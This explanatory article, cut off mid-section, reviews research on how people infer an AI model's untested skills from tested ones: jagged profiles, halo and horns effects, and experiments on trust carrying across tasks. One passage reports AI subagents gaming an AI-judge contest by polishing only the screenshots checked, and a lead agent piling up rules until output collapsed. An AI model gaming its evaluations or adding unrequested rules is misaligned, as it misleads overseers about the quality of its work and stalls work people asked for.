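# How evaluators infer an AI model's untested skills from its tested ones

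## What does it mean to infer an untested skill from a tested one?

People find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, accept almost any task that can be put into words, far more than any set of tests can cover. Anyone who relies on such a model therefore has to guess at some of its skills from its results on other tasks. Employers and teachers make the same kind of guess about people, and it usually works well enough. The guess is riskier with AI models, because a model can excel at a hard task and fail at one that looks like a simpler version of it.

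*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of how this inference can fail. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four tray with one gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia trained a GPT, the kind of neural network that underlies ChatGPT, from scratch on a million written-out solutions to randomly scrambled boards. It failed on only two of 3,000 new boards. But when given a board one move away from solved, the model made a few moves and then failed by trying to slide a tile that had nowhere to go. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right answer was to stop immediately. The model's probabilities did not indicate that it was likely to be wrong, since it assigned more than 97 percent to its first wrong moves.

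The training data explain the failure. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of its solution, so a million random boards contain, on average, less than one. The 3,000 test boards were shuffled the same way, and testing another 3,000 would almost certainly not have revealed the failure. People find nearly solved boards easiest, so anyone who has watched only people would confidently expect a player who can solve the hard boards to solve those too. Bhatia's network is much smaller and simpler than a commercial model and doesn't show how common such gaps are, but it does show that a model can score 99.9 percent and still have one.

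### Jagged profiles

A *jagged capability profile* is a pattern of skills in which a model does well on some tasks and badly on others that people judge similar or easier. The definition depends on how hard people judge the tasks to be as well as on the model's performance. A model's skills could be uneven without misleading anyone if everyone could foresee its weaknesses.

The image of a jagged frontier comes from a field experiment with management consultants, which circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and has since been published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The frontier separates tasks that AI does easily from tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it cannot do. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a note headed *Jagged Intelligence*, about models that could solve complex mathematics problems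 but could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9 or count the r's in "barrier". Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant paper, pointed to it in a reply. *Phrase*, a post on the history of the expression, concludes that Karpathy's wording probably came from the paper.

Researchers have since tried to measure whole profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight broad capabilities for each system tested. The systems differ in overall level but have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition rank among the strongest. Action planning, instrumental reasoning (choosing means to an end) and object permanence (keeping track of things that have gone out of sight) rank among the weakest, although human infants have some grasp of object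 permanence before they can talk.

The labels on such a profile need careful reading. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models are weak in the mental functions that leave little trace in training data, including social reasoning and understanding other minds. The profile and the paper could both be right if models answer written questions about social situations well but handle live situations badly. In that case, an evaluator who reads "social cognition: strong" and expects tact in a negotiation has inferred an untested skill from a tested one, perhaps without noticing.

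### Who has to make the guess

Broadly, an evaluator is anyone who judges what a model can do. A user decides whether to give it the next task and how closely to read the result. An overseer, such as a manager responsible for an AI agent's work, decides which outputs to check. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a shop that an AI system ran for Anthropic's staff. The system sometimes made up the address where customers should send payments, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. A manager who had seen only its fluent messages to customers would have had little reason to check the payment address or the prices.

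Test designers choose which skills an evaluation measures, and so which skills others must infer. Officials then decide whether the results justify releasing or restricting a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that there is no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, which leaves policymakers with a patchwork of benchmarks. It adds that results depend heavily on the test examples and the wording of the prompt. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that it cannot do something dangerous.

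### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let one impression of a person influence all the others. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying army officers' ratings of their men. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats several of his figures as correlations, where 0 means no linear relation between two ratings and 1 means a perfect positive one. One officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. Across eight judges, ratings of general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with ratings of flying ability, a highly specialised skill.

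The encyclopedia article *Halo effect* quotes Thorndike's objection that such correlations were "too high and too even". There is no obvious reason for intelligence to correlate with physique nearly as closely as with leadership, so when every pair of qualities has a similar correlation, the likely source is the rater's overall opinion of the man, which is the halo.

Thorndike had no independent measure of how closely the cadets' qualities were related, and research on halo has had the same problem ever since. Eckes and Jin (2022), who study the marking of written examinations, distinguish "true" halo, the correlation that exists because the qualities are in fact related, from "illusory" halo, the correlation that the rater adds. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt found the two so hard to separate that they proposed a moratorium on using halo indices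 as outcome measures in applied research. Likewise, someone has to measure how closely an AI model's skills are related before calling it an error to expect them to go together.

In people, different skills are moderately correlated. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and a century of mental testing has since found positive correlations among scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning tests. An employer who infers one ability from another is therefore relying on a real correlation, and usually errs only by overestimating its strength. Models' scores on different tests also correlate, but not necessarily for the same pairs of skills or as strongly. An evaluator who expects models to follow the human pattern is engaging in *human projection*, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or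 easy for an AI.

### How large the error can be

*Capability halo error* means overestimating an untested skill because the model did well on tested ones. The evaluator assumes too high a correlation between the tested and untested skills, and the size of the error can be calculated with a little algebra.

Put both skills in standard units: take a model's score, subtract the average for comparable models and divide by the standard deviation, so that 0 means average and 2 means two standard deviations above it. Let *x* be the tested score, *y* the untested one and *r* the correlation between them across those models. A straight-line guess has the form *bx*, and its average squared error is 1 − 2*br* + *b*². That quantity is smallest when *b* equals *r*, so the best guess is

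$$\hat{y} = r\,x$$

Suppose the true correlation between two skills is 0.3, but the evaluator assumes it is 0.8. If a model scores 2 standard deviations above average on the tested skill, the evaluator expects it to score 1.6 above average on the untested one, but the correct estimate is 0.6. The overestimate is one standard deviation, and it grows in proportion to the tested score.

The evaluator is also too sure. Actual values of *y* scatter around the best guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.95 at 0.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this evaluator puts the chance that the model is below average on the untested skill at about 0.4 percent. The true chance is about 26 percent. (The figures 0.8 and 0.3 are illustrations, not measurements of any group of models.)

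The formula also applies to low scores. If the model scores −2, the same evaluator expects −1.6 where −0.6 is right, and so treats one failure as proof of general weakness. Psychologists call this the horns effect. The textbook that repeats Thorndike's figures describes judges who dislike a person and mark that person low on every good quality. Someone who sees a model miscount the letters in a word and concludes that it cannot do mathematics has made this mistake. For an official, it can do more harm than the opposite mistake, because the official may approve a dangerous model that looked foolish in a demonstration. It is also a mistake to assume that skills are unrelated, because an evaluator who sets the correlation at zero expects 0 in the first example and ignores the evidence from the tested score.

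### Two neighbouring problems

Halo error is a mistaken belief about a skill, while *automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. Either can occur without the other. A tired doctor may know that a model is unreliable on drug interactions and still accept its answer, while a colleague who overrates the model may check every line out of habit. Researchers therefore cannot determine how people will use a model from a survey of their beliefs about it, or determine those beliefs from a record of their behaviour.

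An inference can also be wrong because the tested score itself is inflated. Bengio and colleagues point to data contamination, in which a model has trained on questions that later appear in the test and can answer them from memory. They write that most developers do not currently track or disclose it. Suppose a model scores 2 where its real skill would earn 1. An evaluator who uses the correct correlation of 0.3 then expects 0.6 on the untested skill instead of 0.3. An evaluator who wrongly assumes a correlation of 0.8 expects 1.6, more than five times the correct value. Removing contaminated questions would improve both estimates, but it would not correct the second evaluator's assumed correlation.

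### Unevenness in current models

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025, describes AI capabilities as jagged. Leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Irrelevant information in a mathematics problem could significantly lower their accuracy, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. In one study the report cites, models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 percent of those about Ethiopia.

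Part of that picture is already out of date. The experts' list of things AI could not do included working independently on projects that take several days. By November 2026, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news account, an Anthropic engineer had given the company's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, an empty folder and asked it to make a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop. An evaluator who relies on a remembered list of weak spots will soon underrate models in those areas.

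Human experience is still a misleading guide to how models handle longer tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, so at 99 percent per step it completes a hundred-step task only about 37 percent of the time. Mineault and colleagues compared the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time with the length it completes half of the time. Since GPT-4, the first has been about a fifth of the second, which means that success falls somewhat more slowly with task length than it would under a constant risk of error. For people, the first is about a twenty-fifth of the second. At those ratios, a person who completes one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time would complete 25-hour tasks half of the time, whereas a model with the same record would fall to half at about five hours. The ratio for models barely changed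 even as the length of task they could complete grew 240-fold.

Mineault and colleagues argue that the kind of failure matters as well as the number. They asked leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for a web application to practise three chess endgames. The models built a working board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might not manage, but most often filled it with illegal positions. A novice would at least have checked that the exercises worked. The researchers expect that later models may get this example right, and base their argument on how hard it is to predict the next such failure.

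In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton School, considers the question for the models of November 2026. He had used Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In his view, its remaining jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and found no major errors, either in his own checks or in those he ran with other AI models. But the first version was a joyless series of web pages with tests, the next was a children's game, and the model's readings of the poems ignored what Auden had said about them. The model detected none of these faults itself, though each took minutes to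 fix once Mollick pointed it out.

新智元 describes a larger project that went wrong in a similar way. Fable 5.2 and its subagents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, and Mollick then told them to polish those instead of adding more. They set up a contest in which a panel of AI judges compared each revised world with the old version on twelve fixed screenshots, and the revision had to win. The teams began to improve only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this, wrote stricter rules, and added more for every new problem, until the rule book reached 204 sections and 87,500 words. By then output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Nearly every project had critics and checkers, but they looked for faults and added patches, and none checked whether the whole had become too long or dull.

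This is one user's account, without scores or a comparison group, and Mollick concedes that his vague instruction started the trouble. It is still relevant to what a test can reveal. The Auden site would have passed a check for factual mistakes, which many older models would have failed, but a high mark for accuracy would have given an evaluator little information about the model's taste or its sense of when to stop.

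Mollick was more careful with another trial, in which he told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Fable screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. But he did not conclude from the plan that Fable could run the business. He stopped the experiment before finding out, unsure how the model would handle sales and marketing, and guessed that the business would need a few hours of human work a week.

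## Do people carry their judgement of an AI from one task to another?

Participants in experiments have, on average, been less careful than Mollick was with Fable 5.2's business plan. They expect an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated than a person's, and they carry part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. The direct evidence comes mainly from four experiments with lay people. It shows fairly well that this carry-over happens, but it is much weaker on how large the effect is and whether it is a mistake.

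### One ability or several

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, paid 203 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to answer trivia questions and guess how another contestant had done on the same ones. The researchers told half of them that the contestant was a person and the other half that it was an "AI system". The questions came in 16 sets of 12, with four sets each on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed both scores, with a bonus for getting the other contestant's right. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores, while the rest never did.

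The researchers chose their human contestants from the five best and five worst players in a pilot study. For each topic, they then picked language models that scored about as well as the strong players or the weak ones, so that real differences in skill would not decide the result. An AI and a person in the same accuracy group were therefore about equally good at each topic, and their accuracy varied about as much between topics.

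On average, participants without feedback guessed that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 points out of 12 and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Feedback narrowed this difference, but at the end, participants paired with a strong AI still rated it about 0.6 points above an equally strong person.

That is a general overestimate, and it could arise whether people credit an AI with one ability or with many. To separate the two, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. In its simplest form, it gives each contestant *i* an ability *a* and each question set *j* a difficulty *d*, and the score depends only on the difference between them:

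$$x_{ij} = f(a_i - d_j)$$

Here *f* turns the difference into a whole number of correct answers, with some random noise. Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer estimates the values that fit the scores. The researchers replaced the real scores with participants' guesses, so *a* became the ability that participant *i* attributed to the other contestant, and *d* became how difficult the participant thought the set was for that contestant. They fitted one version with a single attributed ability, and another with a separate ability for each of the four topics and a table of correlations among those abilities.

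They held back each participant's last four guesses and compared the probabilities that the versions assigned to them. Chance would give each of the 13 possible scores a probability of 7.7 percent. The single-ability version typically assigned the actual guess about 16 percent and the four-ability version about 18 percent, both for AI and for human contestants. The gain is modest, but the four-ability version also did better on two other measures of fit. Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others.

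The abilities participants attributed to the AI correlated much more strongly across topics than those they attributed to a person, although the true correlations were similar. When the AI was weak, participants in the first round expected it to do about equally well on art, video games and cities. After that round, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it. Feedback on mathematics alone should have raised the mathematics estimate, so the disappointing results on other topics must have lowered it. By the fourth round, the estimates were still closer together than the AI's real scores.

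One reason may be that people can use their own experience to judge what other people find hard. Among participants without feedback, those who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their guess for a human contestant, but gave an AI much the same score regardless. Without a sense of which questions are hard for an AI, a participant may fall back on an overall impression. This is somewhat at odds with human projection, the tendency to assume that what is hard for people is hard for an AI, for which the research abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports strong laboratory evidence.

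To match the contestants, the researchers chose a model for each topic separately, so the "AI system" could be a composite with a human-like profile. Participants were wrong about that contestant, but they might have been more or less wrong about a single real model.

### Starting a new task

The trivia players judged the AI on four topics in rotation, but a chatbot user is more likely to finish one job before starting another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied that situation in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 240 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them one AI assistant for three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The tasks came in random order, with ten items each. On each item, participants chose whether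 to answer or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and then estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

The assistant was a script. It answered correctly 30 percent of the time in grammar, 60 percent in travel and 90 percent in pictures.

Participants whose belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher than another participant's started the next task about 3 points higher in the main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. Starting beliefs depended little on which task came next. For a given previous belief, average starting beliefs for the three tasks were within 3 points of each other, while the assistant's real accuracy differed by up to 60 points across the tasks.

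Participants then learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, would require. The rule needs to know how firmly someone holds a belief. So before each task the researchers asked what participants would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what if it were wrong. From the replies they calculated *n*₀, the number of imaginary past answers that the starting belief was worth. After the *t*-th real answer, belief should then change by

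$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is what a perfect Bayesian would have believed just before. Someone who starts at 70 percent with a firmness of 4 should rise to 76 percent after a correct first answer, or fall to 56 percent after a wrong one. Real changes were about half as large as the rule required, 52 percent in the strictest analysis and 47 percent in a looser one.

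Participants updated their beliefs about half as far as their own replies implied they would. Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because if the replies are an imprecise measure of how firmly people held their beliefs, the calculation will make people look slower to update than they are. To the extent that the shortfall is real, people keep their initial beliefs for longer.

The effect on behaviour was probably small. People who rated the AI 10 points higher had about 20 percent higher odds of handing it the next item. At that rate, a carried-over difference of 3 points would raise the odds by only 5 or 6 percent.

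Mistrust of an AI also carries over to its later answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game in which participants saw a question, a simulated system's answer and its stated confidence, then judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The researchers had invented the questions and left out a necessary fact, so participants could not look up the answers and had to rely mainly on the stated confidence. In the main experiment, five wrong answers given with high confidence lowered later bets to about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that had not seen those errors.

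In two further groups of 31 people each, the system made confident errors on only one type of question, trivia for one group and mathematics for the other. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other type, where the system performed no worse than before. People could also bet the full 10 cents that an answer was wrong, so the size of a bet did not directly measure trust in the system. They probably carried over doubt about how to interpret the confidence figure from one type of question to the other.

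### Similar tasks, different tasks and other systems

The more alike people think two tasks are, the more they carry their judgement of an AI from one to the other. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied 32 people recruited at a university, using a real household robot, which picked up objects and moved around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked and negotiated junctions. In each setting, participants sorted 12 tasks by kind and difficulty, then watched the machine either succeed at two tasks from one group or fail at both. Before and after watching, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do three other tasks.

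After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot on an unseen task differed from their trust on the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if the tasks were of the same kind, and 1.78 points if they were not. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because it was shaped like a bottle the robot had already picked up. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot overall, but their scores mostly reflected their opinion of the performance they had just seen. The scores correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in tasks of the kind and difficulty they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other kind.

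Soh and colleagues also report that some trust carried over from one kind of task to the other, because the average change in trust between the two kinds was above zero in both settings. This evidence is weaker than it seems. They measured change as the absolute difference between two ratings, which is never negative, so random variation in the ratings would also produce an average above zero. Their finding that ratings changed more for similar tasks is more reliable, since random variation should affect similar and different tasks equally.

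Task difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. After participants saw the car succeed, their trust in it for an easier task differed from their trust in it for the task they had just seen by 1.25 points, and for a harder task by 2.43 points. They were more willing to assume that a machine that can do a hard task can do an easy one than the reverse. That assumption is sensible when the same tasks are hard for both people and the machine, but it would have misled anyone watching Bhatia's puzzle solver.

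A bad impression can even spread to systems that the person has never used. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalise an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's, based on 13 preregistered studies of AI in public services with 3,724 participants. Dai, Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), and attribute it largely to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) tested people on several tasks with different algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people in that study less willing to use unrelated ones.

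Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) that one AI's bad conduct lowered people's opinion of AIs in general. Their study is about moral character and says little about skill, but it fits the idea that people treat AIs as members of one fairly uniform group. If so, an official who has watched one company's chatbot fail could easily underrate another company's model.

### Carry-over or general trustfulness?

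Some people think well of machines in general. They will rate an assistant highly on both grammar and travel without inferring either from the other, and a researcher who compares people will still find that the two ratings correlate. This could explain much of the apparent carryover between tasks. Even if nobody made any inference, and each rating were just a personal level of optimism plus noise, the regression that Biswas and colleagues used would give a slope equal to the share of variation in beliefs that comes from personal optimism. If that share were 30 percent, a 10-point difference at the end of one task would go with a 3-point difference at the start of the next, which is roughly what they found.

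The researchers had good reason to worry about this. In their data, each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. Yet when they tested for carry-over, they adjusted for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking, but not for general trust. A table in their appendix reports a stricter check that removes the effect of every stable trait by comparing each participant only with themselves. In that check, the slope falls from 0.30 to 0.04, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.14.

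Taken at face value, this would mean that most of the headline result is trustfulness. But the check has only two observations per person, and it can also understate carry-over. Suppose someone happens to start the second task unusually hopeful. Because people update slowly, they will probably finish it hopeful too, then start the third at a more ordinary level. Their high final belief is then followed by a lower starting belief, which counts against carry-over even if carry-over is real. The estimate of 0.04 is therefore probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

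The random order of the tasks offers a better test, because trustful people were as likely as anyone else to have just done the task with 90 percent accuracy. In an analysis that used only the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, each extra point of accuracy raised people's starting belief on the next task by 0.088 points. Coming from the picture questions instead of the grammar questions therefore raised it by about 5 points out of 100. Personal traits can't explain this difference, but the assistant's accuracy was tied to the type of task, so some other feature of the picture questions might have impressed people. The figure may also understate the total effect of experience, because everyone had used the assistant on both other tasks by the third one, and the comparison there measures only the effect of which came last.

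Five points is not much after ten consecutive items with an assistant that was right three times as often. It also can't be compared directly with the 3-to-4-point figure, which measures differences in belief, not accuracy. It seems that carry-over in this experiment was real, and that the 3-to-4-point figure mixes it with trustfulness in unknown proportions.

The trivia experiment has the same weakness. Its correlations compare participants with one another, so the AI's abilities would appear more closely linked if people simply disagreed more about AI in general than about human trivia players. The falling estimates for mathematics are better evidence, because participants' fixed traits cannot make the average guess change. The betting game also largely avoids this problem, because Dhuliawala and colleagues estimated the drop by comparing each person's bets before and after the errors.

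### When carrying a belief over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset as the rational benchmark, meaning that a belief about grammar should not influence the starting belief about travel. This is disputable because, by the rule given earlier for inferring one score from another, the best slope is the correlation between the two skills across AI systems, if accuracy varies about as much on both tasks. A slope of 0.3 is therefore right if the correlation is 0.3, while a slope of zero is right only if the skills are unrelated or the user already knows how good this system is at the new task.

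It is reasonable to expect some relation between a model's skills at the two tasks, because the same developer trained it for both, and a developer with more computing power or better data will probably improve many skills together. An experiment with scripted answers cannot show how strong that relation is among real models. The script also gave the assistant an odd pair of scores that few people could have foreseen. It was right about pictures 90 percent of the time but about grammar only 30 percent of the time, when random guesses about whether a sentence was grammatical would have been right 50 percent of the time.

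Soh and colleagues assumed the opposite, that transferring trust between tasks is rational, and built a model of trust on that basis. The model assumes that similar tasks have similar chances of success. It represents the words in each task description as numbers and uses the distance between descriptions to measure similarity. It then updates trust by Bayes' rule, so a success raises trust most in the most similar tasks. For people whose ratings were not used to fit it, the best purely Bayesian version predicted trust in the household robot with an average error of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for a model with one overall level of trust and 0.25 for one in which trust never changed.

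Adding a neural network to correct the Bayesian updates barely helped on that test. It helped more in predicting trust on driving tasks that the model had not seen, reducing the error from 0.19 to 0.16. The researchers concluded that trust is "not purely Bayesian", which seems fair, but modelling people as rational observers who reason from similarity predicts their trust nearly as well.

Such an observer is only as accurate as its judgement of which tasks are similar. The version with the neural network predicted that a person who had seen the robot steer around obstacles would trust it at 0.83 to "navigate to the moon", because the wording resembles that of tasks the robot could do. People would not make this mistake about the moon, but they may make a similar one about two written tasks that look alike to them and differ greatly for a language model.

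In the betting game, it was also reasonable for people to carry their mistrust from mathematics to trivia. Both types of question came with the same kind of confidence figure, so someone who had learned that it could be badly wrong about mathematics had some reason to doubt it on trivia.

Relying on an overall impression is harder to defend once there is direct evidence. The correlation between tasks matters when the user knows nothing about how the system does on the new task. As results come in, they should count for more and the old task for less. By the last round of the trivia experiment, participants with feedback had seen the AI's results on 36 questions in each topic, enough to estimate its average score to within about one point in 12. They still kept their estimates for the topics too close together. Participants who updated at half the Bayesian rate had a similar problem. On this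 evidence, people's first guess about a new task may be quite reasonable, and their clearer error is being slow to give it up.

### Lay participants and scripted systems

All four experiments used lay people, either online workers or people who answered advertisements at a university, rather than specialists judging an AI in their own field. The machines also differed a lot from current AI models. The trivia contestants were language models from 2023 or earlier, Soh and colleagues programmed the robot's successes and failures in advance, and the other two systems were simulations.

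Expertise in a field could weaken or strengthen carry-over. A specialist should be better at seeing that two tasks in the field need different skills, but may also have a firmer overall opinion of the tool. Biswas and colleagues' findings on knowledge of AI are not encouraging. Participants who scored higher on AI literacy started with a higher opinion of the assistant, and adjusting for literacy left the carry-over slope unchanged.

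A small study of a real, recent agent had somewhat different results. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. They trusted it least, at 3.10 out of 5, when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting. They did not react the same way when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although a mistake there could have done them more harm. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students decided how much to trust the agent separately for each task.

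This is only partial evidence against the idea that people have one global opinion of an AI. The students' answers reflected both how skilled they thought the agent was and how willing they were to let it act. A student could think the agent writes good emails and still not want it to send one, because a sent email can't be recalled. The study also did not test whether a good experience on one task raised trust at the start of the next. Trust can differ between tasks and still rise and fall together, as it did among the trivia players, who distinguished four abilities in the AI but expected them to be closely related.

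## Which successes and failures do people take as signs of wider ability?

People raise their opinion of an AI more when it succeeds at a task humans find hard, and lower it more when it fails at one they find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace this pattern to human projection, which they model mathematically and test in three experiments.

### How projection works

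Dreyfuss and Raux use the single-ability version of item response theory to describe how people think, whereas the researchers in the trivia experiment used the theory to analyse guesses. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person judging an AI's mathematics assumes that the AI has one level of ability and that each problem has one level of difficulty.

The person knows how hard a problem is for people but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for an AI, and so mixes the two:

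$$\tilde{\delta}_{\text{AI}} = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

Here λ is the degree of projection, which runs from 0, where a person judges each problem by how hard it is for the AI, to 1, where they judge it only by how hard it is for people. The vaguer a person's idea of what is hard for AI, the closer λ is to 1.

A small example shows why some results count for more than others. Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 96 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80 percent and 20 percent. If the solver gets one hard problem right, the chance that it is strong rises from 50 percent to 60/(60 + 20), or 75 percent. Getting an easy problem right raises it only to 55 percent. Failing a hard problem lowers it to 33 percent, and failing an easy one lowers it to 17 percent. The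 strongest evidence about ability therefore comes from solving a hard problem or failing an easy one.

This reasoning is sound when the solver is a person. But if an AI's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, and someone who lowers the estimate to 17 percent has lowered it too far.

### Predicting ChatGPT's school mathematics

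Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured how hard each question was for people by giving the same questions to adults online and counting the wrong answers. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the adults 67 percent. ChatGPT failed about one question in five at every level of human difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easiest questions and much better on the hardest.

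Next, 911 participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on a set of questions, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, participants put ChatGPT's chance at 80 percent, which was almost exactly right. But they put it at about 90 percent for the easiest questions and 65 percent for the hardest, although ChatGPT's actual accuracy was about the same on both. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, participants lowered their estimates by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person.

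A very able solver does fairly well even on hard mathematics questions, so the smaller figure for ChatGPT could reflect a high opinion of its mathematics rather than weaker projection. To check this, the researchers looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the other person. These participants' estimates for that person fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have judged ChatGPT much as they would have judged a person who was very good at mathematics.

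The trivia players had relied much less on their own sense of difficulty when they judged an AI. This may be because they judged 12 questions at a time, and sets of questions probably differ less in difficulty than single questions.

In the last part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance of success on one hard question, saw the result of another question, and revised their estimate. A success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate for ChatGPT about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

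The larger effect, the greater weight participants gave to successes on hard questions, is harder to interpret. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard question, so they may have given more weight to a hard success simply because the two questions were similar, as Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge. Similarity would also have made failures on hard questions seem more relevant, but participants reacted more to failures on easy questions. This smaller effect is therefore better evidence of projection.

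### Why the model predicts all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out how a firm that projects would use an AI over time. Suppose the firm has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. People succeed at 78 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones, and the AI succeeds at 66 percent of both. The firm should give the hard tasks to the AI and the easy ones to people, but if it projects fully (a λ of 1), it can't settle on that arrangement.

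If the firm starts by giving the AI only the hard tasks, it sees the AI succeed at 66 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for people. The firm thinks success depends on a single ability, so it concludes that the AI has more of that ability than people do and should also beat them on the easy tasks. In the simplest version of item response theory, greater ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The AI's odds on the hard tasks are 6.5 times those of people, so the firm expects it to succeed at 96 percent of the easy tasks and gives it those too.

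If the firm starts with the easy tasks instead, it sees the AI succeed at 66 percent of them, compared with 78 percent for people, and concludes that the AI is less able than people. By the same calculation, it expects the AI to succeed at only 14 percent of hard tasks, and stops using the AI altogether.

Once the AI does everything, the firm sees it succeed at 66 percent of easy tasks and 66 percent of hard ones. No single level of ability would produce that result, so the firm chooses the level that fits best. In the simple version, with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, that choice depends only on the overall average, which is 66 percent for the AI and about 50 percent for people. The firm therefore concludes that the AI is more able and keeps it on every task, including the easy ones that people do better. Using no AI can also persist, because the firm then never sees results that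 could correct a low opinion of the AI.

The same reasoning can make a firm reject a useful AI. If the AI succeeded at 66 percent of hard tasks but only 30 percent of easy ones, its average would be 48 percent. The firm would not use it, even though it was nearly three times as good as people at the hard tasks. In an extension of the model, projection first delays adoption as an AI improves, then leads firms to use it for too many tasks.

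The prediction depends on the firm never doubting that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI. A manager who compared success rates on the easy tasks would see that the AI succeeds 66 percent of the time and people 78 percent, and would give those tasks back to people.

### A named assistant and a black box

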